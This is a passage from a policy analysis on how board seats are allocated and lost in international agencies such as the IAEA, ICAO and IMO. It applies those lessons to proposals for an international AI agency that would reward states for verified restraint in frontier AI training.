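Russia then began to lose council seats it had held for years. In October 2022 it received 80 votes for the ICAO Council, six fewer than it needed. In late 2023 it lost its seats on the IMO Council and on the OPCW's Executive Council, to which Ukraine, Poland and Lithuania were elected. It ran again for the ICAO Council in September 2025 but received 87 votes when it needed 93. It also failed to return to the IMO Council that November. During the same period the IAEA Board designated Russia every year, and Russia kept its place on the ILO's list.

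The rules for the ICAO and IMO councils do not mention conduct. Both set a test of a state's importance to transport, but governments vote in secret and do not have to explain how they applied it. The war also may not have been the reason for every vote against Russia. Russia had re-registered hundreds of leased foreign aircraft as its own, a serious matter for an aviation agency. At the IMO, Liberia, which has one of the world's largest ship registries, competed for the same group of seats, and some governments may have thought it had the better claim.

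The OPCW's case gives less reason to hope that elections will enforce an agency's own rules. Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018, and in 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with a similar substance. Russia kept its seat on the Executive Council after both incidents and lost it only after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Similarly, South Africa lost its IAEA seat over apartheid rather than its nuclear programme.

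### Why the IAEA Board kept Russia

Russia's Western critics made up a much larger share of the IAEA Board than of the ICAO or IMO assembly, so the IAEA's practice of leaving designation to the Board instead of the whole membership does not easily explain why Russia fared better at the IAEA. On the Board of 2025-26, Canada, the United States, Australia, Japan, the eight West European members, Lithuania and Romania had 14 of the 35 votes, or 40%. Russia lost in the ICAO and IMO assemblies because many other governments also failed to support it.

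The voting method probably mattered more. In a secret ballot, a government can withhold its vote from Russia without offending it in public. A candidate also needs a majority, so leaving a space blank on the ballot can help defeat it. At the IAEA, renewal is the normal outcome, and opponents must object openly and then find a majority, which is 18 governors if all 35 vote. The 14 Western and allied members would have needed four more.

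They would also have needed a replacement, because if the Board left Russia out of the worldwide ten, it would have to designate another state as the most advanced in Eastern Europe. Ukraine would be a natural choice politically, but choosing it would imply that it was ahead of Russia in atomic technology. The majority in 1977 made an equally implausible judgement in Egypt's favour. It could do so openly because most governments supported condemning apartheid, whereas many now avoid taking sides over Ukraine.

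Short terms help less than one might expect. Designated IAEA members serve one year, the shortest term in the table, and Russia has passed every review. Frequent votes are useful mainly when the result is in doubt, though they do limit how long a council must wait to replace a member. Russia won its last IMO term in December 2021, two months before the invasion, and kept the seat for almost two years.

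The vague criteria that let the Board drop South Africa are much less useful for encouraging restraint, because a country can't be sure in advance that giving up a weapons programme would improve its chances of a seat. Secret ballots have the same weakness. Article 23 at least sets out what governments should consider, but nobody can check whether they did, because they vote in secret.

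## How an international AI agency could give seats for restraint

The founders of an AI agency could write restraint into the rules for board seats from the start, since they would not be bound by the IAEA's words "most advanced" or the practices that have grown up around them. The main designs of 2025 and 2026 don't do this, and most of them also leave open how a state could lose a seat.

### Board seats in existing proposals

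An "IAEA for AI" was a popular idea in 2023, when UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported it. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) describes his support and then sets out its own draft treaty for a moratorium on dangerous AI development.

In November 2026 Guterres made a less specific proposal, urging governments at a summit in Barbados to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he asked the Security Council for common methods of evaluating and verifying those risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Neither report mentions a board or a way of choosing its members. In July he had said that "every nation needs a seat at the table",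 according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Giving every nation a seat would require a conference of all members rather than a small executive board.

The most detailed designs come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the race towards superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by four MIRI researchers (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), contains a draft treaty. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs, and require approval for those above 10²² FLOP.

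An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives the two countries' substantial lead in AI as the reason for choosing them. Other states could join later, but Scher and colleagues leave the choice of states to bargaining. Until then, the Council could invite some of them to its discussions and show them sensitive information without giving them a vote, much as the IAEA Board did with Ghana and Tunisia in 1962.

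Under consensus, either country could block a challenge inspection of a suspected site on its territory, and presumably also a finding that it had broken the agreement. The penalties for a violation include extra monitoring, loss of AI hardware and sanctions, but not loss of a Council seat. Scher and colleagues rely instead on each power's intelligence services and its right to take "protective actions" against a violator, with military force as a last resort.

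*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another MIRI draft, proposes an agency closer to the IAEA. It was published on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a 2025 book about superintelligence. The proposed International Superintelligence Agency would have a 15-member council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each have a seat, and a conference of all parties would fill the other ten by region. No member would have a veto, and a majority could approve a challenge inspection.

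The drafters describe this council as modelled on the IAEA's, but the IAEA's founders never adopted the Soviet proposal to reserve seats for permanent Security Council members. Reserving seats this way suits AI even less than it suited nuclear energy. Russia would have a permanent seat however far its AI industry fell behind, while the Netherlands and South Korea, which supply machines and memory chips that leading developers need, would have to compete for elected seats.

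China has meanwhile set up its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine states signed its founding agreement in July 2026. By November it had 38 founding members, and China was the first to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, went through WAICO's agreement article by article. Every member apparently sits on the Council, so no state has to earn a seat. The Council tries to reach consensus. If it can't, it decides by two thirds of the members present and voting, and two thirds of all members make a quorum. If all 38 founders ratify, the quorum will be 26 members, and 18 votes could be enough for a decision. Any state can apply to join, and Magliveras found no criteria for admission.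 A member can withdraw with a year's notice, but he describes no procedure for suspending or expelling one.

An earlier plan may have been more selective. A commentary by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) promised tiered membership that "rewards commitment to shared standards", as well as voting rights for companies. Magliveras mentions only one role for companies under the signed agreement, that of donor.

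| Design | Who sits on the council | How it decides | How a state can lose its seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| If Anyone Builds It | Five permanent Security Council members, ten elected states | Majority, or two thirds to appoint or recall the director | Elected terms end after two years |
| Scher and colleagues | United States and China at first | Consensus | No rule short of leaving the agreement |
| WAICO, as Magliveras describes it | All members | Consensus, then two thirds | Withdrawal |

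WAICO's open membership helps Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, which cannot win an IAEA Board seat because no area group has admitted them. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists all four as WAICO members. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, also points out that most members have limited technological capabilities. Few of them could train a frontier (leading-edge) AI model, so a WAICO seat is not evidence that they have shown restraint.

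*New AI safety treaty paper out* summarises a proposed treaty under which an international network of AI safety institutes, rather than a board of states, would audit large AI projects and could pause them. Most of these institutes are government bodies that test models. Governments would still have to agree on which institutes belonged to the network, which raises a similar question to allocating board seats.

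### What a capability rule would do

If an AI agency copied Article VI and gave seats to the states most advanced in AI, the United States and China would come first on any plausible measure. This is an advantage because their restraint matters most. A board without them could supervise every other state and hardly slow frontier AI development. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years.

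The rule would do more harm further down the ranking. If the ten most advanced states got seats, the government in eleventh place would have an extra reason to subsidise a national AI company and buy chips.

In the condition for accepting a seat in return for restraint, S + M + B > F, the seat's status (S) and practical value (M) count in favour of holding back. Under a capability rule they change sides, because the state gets the seat by building. It then holds back only if

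B > F + S + M.

If, as before, the other benefits of restraint (B) are worth 6 to a state and the seat is worth 2, the state would hold back under a capability rule only if what it forgoes (F) were worth less than 4. The limit would be 6 with no seat and 8 with a seat for restraint, so the choice of rule matters for governments whose F is between 4 and 8. Most governments that want frontier AI want it for wealth or military strength, so for many of them F will be well above 8.

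How the agency measured capability would matter too. A leading state could stop training frontier models and keep its seat if the agency counted computing capacity, but it would fall in the ranking and might eventually lose its seat if the agency tested each country's latest models. An agency that had to use a capability rule should therefore count computing capacity, although this would also reward countries for buying chips.

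A rule can reward restraint only if some states are free to do what others forgo. Under MIRI's agreement, no party could train above the limit, so nobody could earn a seat by abstaining. The four designs below are for a looser regime, or for the years before a ban, when some countries still train frontier models.

### A reserved class for states that abstain

The most direct design reserves some seats for states that could train frontier models but verifiably do not. A board of 20 might have five such seats. To qualify, a state would need to have enough computing capacity for frontier training, open its large data centres to inspectors, and train no model above an agreed limit. The holders would have the same vote and rights as other members.

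The difficulty is deciding how much capacity a state needs to qualify. If the threshold is low, many states will qualify without giving up anything, and the seat will bring little status. But a high threshold gives a country just below it a reason to build data centres so that it can promise not to train frontier models in them.

This second problem is worse for AI than for nuclear weapons. An enrichment plant that a country doesn't need for its power stations is an expensive way to earn a seat. But chips that could train a frontier model can also run existing models for hospitals and businesses. A government could build a data centre it wanted anyway, forgo training frontier models there and ask for a seat.

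Supporters of the design could reply that a data centre under inspection is safer than one outside it. That is true as long as the state stays in the agreement. Scher and colleagues would require a departing state to give twelve months' notice and, during that time, to hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips. If the agency could enforce this rule, the extra capacity would be much less worrying. The agency could also refuse to count anything built after a certain date, though that has drawbacks too.

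### Scoring the computing capacity a state forgoes

If more states qualified than there were seats, the agency might rank them by how much they had given up. In an illustration with four imaginary countries and arbitrary units of computing capacity, each country's score is the capacity it could use for frontier training minus the capacity it does use.

| Country | Could use | Uses | Forgoes (score) |
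|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Q | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| R | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Q comes first while still using 30 units for frontier training, which is more than R's whole capacity. This is defensible, since Q has taken more computing out of frontier training than R has. But R is the only country in the table that had the means to train frontier models and gave up such training completely. If P cut its use from 100 units to 60, it would score 40 and rank first while remaining the largest developer.

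R can also overtake Q without any further restraint. If it builds another 20 units and forgoes all 40, its score rises to 40. R trains no frontier models before or after the expansion, but it now has twice the capacity to train them if it changes its mind.

Ranking countries by the share of capacity they forgo doesn't solve the problem. R would score 100% and would gain nothing by building. Q would score 50%, but if it added 60 units and used none of them for frontier training, it would forgo 90 of its 120 units and its score would rise to 75%. A country with a single unit could also match R by forgoing that unit.

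Any formula based only on present capacity and use will give S a reason to build capacity if it rewards R's restraint. To distinguish restraint from inability, the formula must score R, which has 20 units it doesn't use for training, above S, which has none. S can then raise its score by acquiring 20 units and not using them for training, since its capacity and use would then be identical to R's.

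### Fixing a baseline

The agency can remove the incentive by measuring capacity at an earlier date. A country's score would be its capacity on that date minus its present use, with a minimum of zero. R would then score 20 no matter how many chips it bought later.

The drawback is that the ranking would be frozen. P could never score more than 100, Q more than 60 or R more than 20, and S would always score zero. R could pass Q only if Q went back to using more than 40 units for training. A country that was poor on the chosen date could build a large computing industry, decline to train frontier models and still get no credit. Its complaint would be much like Iran's about the IAEA's "quasi-permanent" members.

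The date must also come before anyone expects it to matter. If negotiators announced in January that capacity at the end of the year would count, governments would have eleven months to buy chips. A date in the past would avoid this rush, but the agency would need records that may not exist. The chip registers in MIRI's draft would not be due until 120 days after the agreement took effect, so the agency would have to estimate earlier capacity from sales, electricity use and intelligence reports.

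A moving baseline would be a compromise. If the agency counted each country's capacity as it stood ten years before, S would get credit for what it built, but only ten years later. A government that values a benefit 10% less for each year of delay would treat a seat ten years away as worth about 35% of a seat today. The delay would weaken S's reason to build but not remove it. However, AI changes so fast that a country's capacity ten years ago is a poor guide to what it gives up today.

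Better algorithms cause another problem for partial restraint. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, Q's 30 units would achieve as much after one year as 90 do now, and after two years as much as 270. Q would still score 30 for restraint while training models far more capable than any P can build today.

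A precise ranking therefore seems a bad basis for seats. The agency would do better to consider only states that have stopped all frontier training and that had a minimum capacity at a past date. Members could then elect seat holders from the states that met both requirements. Latecomers would still be at a disadvantage, but a state that had qualified would gain nothing from having more chips.

### Restraint as a condition of eligibility

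An agency could instead keep ordinary seats, filled by region or capability, but let only states that meet a standard of conduct hold them. The chemical weapons organisation does something like this, since every member has renounced the weapons. The agency would not need to rank states by their restraint. A country far from the frontier of AI would meet the standard without giving anything up, but it would still have to win a seat in the usual way, so the number of seats would not grow.

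A strict standard, under which only states without frontier training could sit on the board, would shut out the countries the agency needs most. The United States and China would have to stop their leading companies' frontier training or accept rules made without them, and they would probably stay away. The United States strongly objected when the UN General Assembly approved a 40-member scientific panel on AI in February 2026, according to LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). That September, President Trump and leading technology executives reached an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, as The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports. A government that prefers self-regulation and objects to a scientific panel is unlikely to give up frontier training for a board seat.

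The agency could start with conditions the leading states might accept and tighten them on a timetable set in the founding treaty. At first, a board member might have to declare its large training runs and report serious incidents. After three years it would also have to admit inspectors, and after six it would have to respect a limit on training. Scher and colleagues sketch a similar path for their agreement, which would begin with transparency and confidence-building measures.

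In the early years such a rule would reward openness rather than restraint. Openness is still useful, because other states can't credit a state with restraint until they can see what it is doing. The leading states might keep their seats during the easy stages, then leave or demand a delay when the limit came into force. With a timetable in the treaty, they would at least have to win support for changing it.

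### Separate majorities

Both designs so far give each abstaining state a single vote on a board where other states may outvote it. A third design would divide the board into states that train frontier models and states that abstain, and require a majority in each group. International cocoa agreements have long counted the votes of exporting and importing countries separately. *Lit review of some international organisations* quotes the legal scholars Eric Posner and Alan Sykes, who call this kind of arrangement "cameralism".

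With six states in the first group and twelve in the second, a decision would need at least four votes from the first and seven from the second. The developers could not raise the limit on training without the consent of the abstaining states. This would make a seat more valuable in practice, because together those states could veto decisions about the technology they had given up.

The developers would also have a veto, and any three of the six could use it to block an inspection of a fellow developer. If the United States and China were the only developers, a majority of the group would require both votes, so either country could block any decision, as in MIRI's two-member council.

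The agency could limit the damage by requiring separate majorities only for decisions that loosen the rules, such as raising a training limit or granting an exemption. A simple majority of the whole board could order an inspection or tighten a limit. In a deadlock, the existing limits would stay in place.

Keeping the limit fixed would still be risky, because a fixed limit becomes looser every year as algorithms improve. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model that would have needed 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP the year before. The limit would therefore have to fall on a set schedule unless both groups agreed to stop the reductions. Developers would resist such a rule, but without it they could loosen the limit by refusing to agree on a new one.

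The two groups also give states an incentive to resume frontier training. A state that did so would move from a group of twelve to a group of six, where it would have one vote in seven instead of one in twelve. A waiting period without a vote, perhaps of five years, would remove most of the gain.

### Automatic suspension

Under the last design, a state that breaks the rules loses its vote without the board having to agree. The IAEA already does this for unpaid bills. A member that owes two years' contributions loses its vote, although the General Conference can make an exception. An AI agency could do the same to a state that trains a model above the limit, hides a large cluster of chips or refuses entry to inspectors. Scher and colleagues' draft would give a state 24 hours to admit inspectors once the Council had approved a challenge inspection.

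This would reverse the burden of finding votes, which helped keep Russia on the IAEA Board. A suspended state's allies would need the votes to restore it. If restoration took two thirds of the board, excluding the suspended state, a small group of allies would not be enough.

Suspension might also drive a country away just when the agency most needed contact with it. Sigvard Eklund made that argument about South Africa in 1979, and North Korea left the IAEA after the Board acted against it. The best answer is to suspend only the state's vote. The state could still attend and speak, and it would still have to admit inspectors. Some governments would leave anyway, but they would have less of a grievance.

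A harder problem is that a state could be suspended by mistake. Evidence of a secret training run might come from a rival's intelligence service and be difficult to check. Suspension should therefore depend on things inspectors can observe themselves, such as a locked gate or an undeclared building full of chips. A state should also be able to appeal to independent experts within weeks.

The threat of losing its vote would hardly stop a government that believed it was close to a decisive lead in AI. Any reserved class of seats would still need a suspension rule, mainly to protect the meaning of a seat. If a state could earn a reserved seat by abstaining from training, then resume and stay on the board until its term ended, other governments would soon stop treating the seat as a sign of restraint.

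### Verification

All four designs depend on inspectors being able to tell who is training what. MIRI's draft would require states to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, in a declared building open to monitoring. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Each state would update its register of clusters at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

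Those intervals are long compared with the time a violation takes. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to do a run of 10²² FLOP, so a run of 10²⁴ would take them nearly two years. But 1,000 of the chips running at full speed could finish it in about twelve days. A hidden cluster of that size could complete a banned run between two updates of the register, and dozens between two yearly decisions about a board seat. An agency that awarded seats for abstaining would need to monitor declared sites continuously and have a good chance of finding undeclared ones.

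Inspectors must also distinguish training a new model from running an old one on the same chips. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need regular physical access until engineers can build tamper-resistant monitoring into the chips. Research is harder to monitor than training. A country could train nothing itself while its scientists developed more efficient methods for others to use, and the main ways to detect this are intelligence work, interviews and whistleblowers.

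The agency would also have to decide which country to credit when a data centre isn't used for frontier training. An American company may own one in the Persian Gulf and rent it to a developer in Europe. If the agency looked only at location, a government could forbid frontier training at home, let its companies continue it abroad and still claim a seat. A workable rule might count a cluster as forgone only if the host country and the owner's government had both ruled out frontier training there, and count any such training against both.

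A drawback of accepting inspection is that outsiders learn about a country's industry. In Scher and colleagues' design, the technical body would pass everything it learned to the United States and China, so an abstaining state would reveal its data centres to two competitors and see much less in return. *If Anyone Builds It* proposes that the agency keep reports on declared training runs confidential unless it finds a violation. Equal access to inspection findings could be one of the more useful benefits of a reserved seat.

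### Who would choose the holders

At the IAEA, sitting board members can vote on their own renewal. An AI agency could instead have inspectors certify which states had met the published conditions, and have the conference of all members elect the seat holders from that list. A state would then know how to become eligible, though the election could still depend on friendships and rivalries unrelated to AI.

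Certification would shift some of the political contest to control of the inspectors. Under MIRI's two-member design, the United States and China would appoint the technical body's director for a four-year term, renewable once, and could dismiss the director at any time. The director might therefore hesitate to certify a state that either country disliked. A single, longer term, with dismissal only by a large majority of all members, would give the director more independence.

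The UN's scientific panel on AI is another candidate. Guterres told the Security Council that the panel gives all countries the same evidence to work from. But it has no inspectors, and American opposition would make its verdict on a particular country easy to dismiss. It would be better suited to advising each year on what counts as frontier training, because a definition written into a treaty would soon be out of date. National AI safety institutes have more experience testing models, but most belong to governments whose conduct they would have to judge.

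### Keeping the seats open to change

Even well-designed seats will eventually go to the wrong states if members cannot revise the rule for assigning them. The IAEA's 1999 amendment has stalled because two thirds of a growing membership must accept it. Counting only the states that were members when an amendment was adopted would keep the number of required acceptances fixed, but would not make governments ratify.

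MIRI's two drafts differ on how seats could be changed. Scher and colleagues would let the Executive Council amend the agreement by consensus, without ratification by the other parties. The United States and China could therefore add a member within days, or never add one. Other parties could recommend an amendment, but the Council could ignore them. *If Anyone Builds It* leaves the details of its seats to an annex, which a conference of all parties could revise if the council recommended it, but the five permanent seats are in the main text of the treaty.

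WAICO may be the most flexible. Its 38-member Council is already larger than the IAEA Board, and if membership grows it will probably want a smaller executive. The agreement allows the Council to set up subsidiary bodies, so it could create such a committee with any rule for seats, and abolish it later, without a new treaty.

An expiry date would put more pressure on seat holders. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes a joint project to develop human-level AI that would avoid locking in major decisions where possible. Its preferred model is Intelsat, which ran the first global network of communications satellites. Intelsat began in 1964 under interim agreements that gave the United States 61% of the votes and set a date for members to begin reviewing the agreements. The permanent agreements, in force from 1973, capped any member's share at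 40%.

An AI agency could do the same with its seats. Under its treaty, every special class of seat, whether for capability or restraint, might lapse after six years unless two thirds of the members renewed it, and all seats would then be elected. This rule would give holders of special seats a reason to bargain, because they would lose those seats if negotiations failed, whereas holders of designated seats at the IAEA keep theirs.

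The United States and China might refuse to join on those terms, and an agency without them would have few frontier developers to restrain. The founders could guarantee them seats for a longer first period, say twelve years, while the other special classes came up for renewal after six. Intelsat's example suggests that a leading power may accept a smaller share of the votes later if it starts with a large one. However, the United States was giving up votes over satellites, which mattered much less to its security than AI does.
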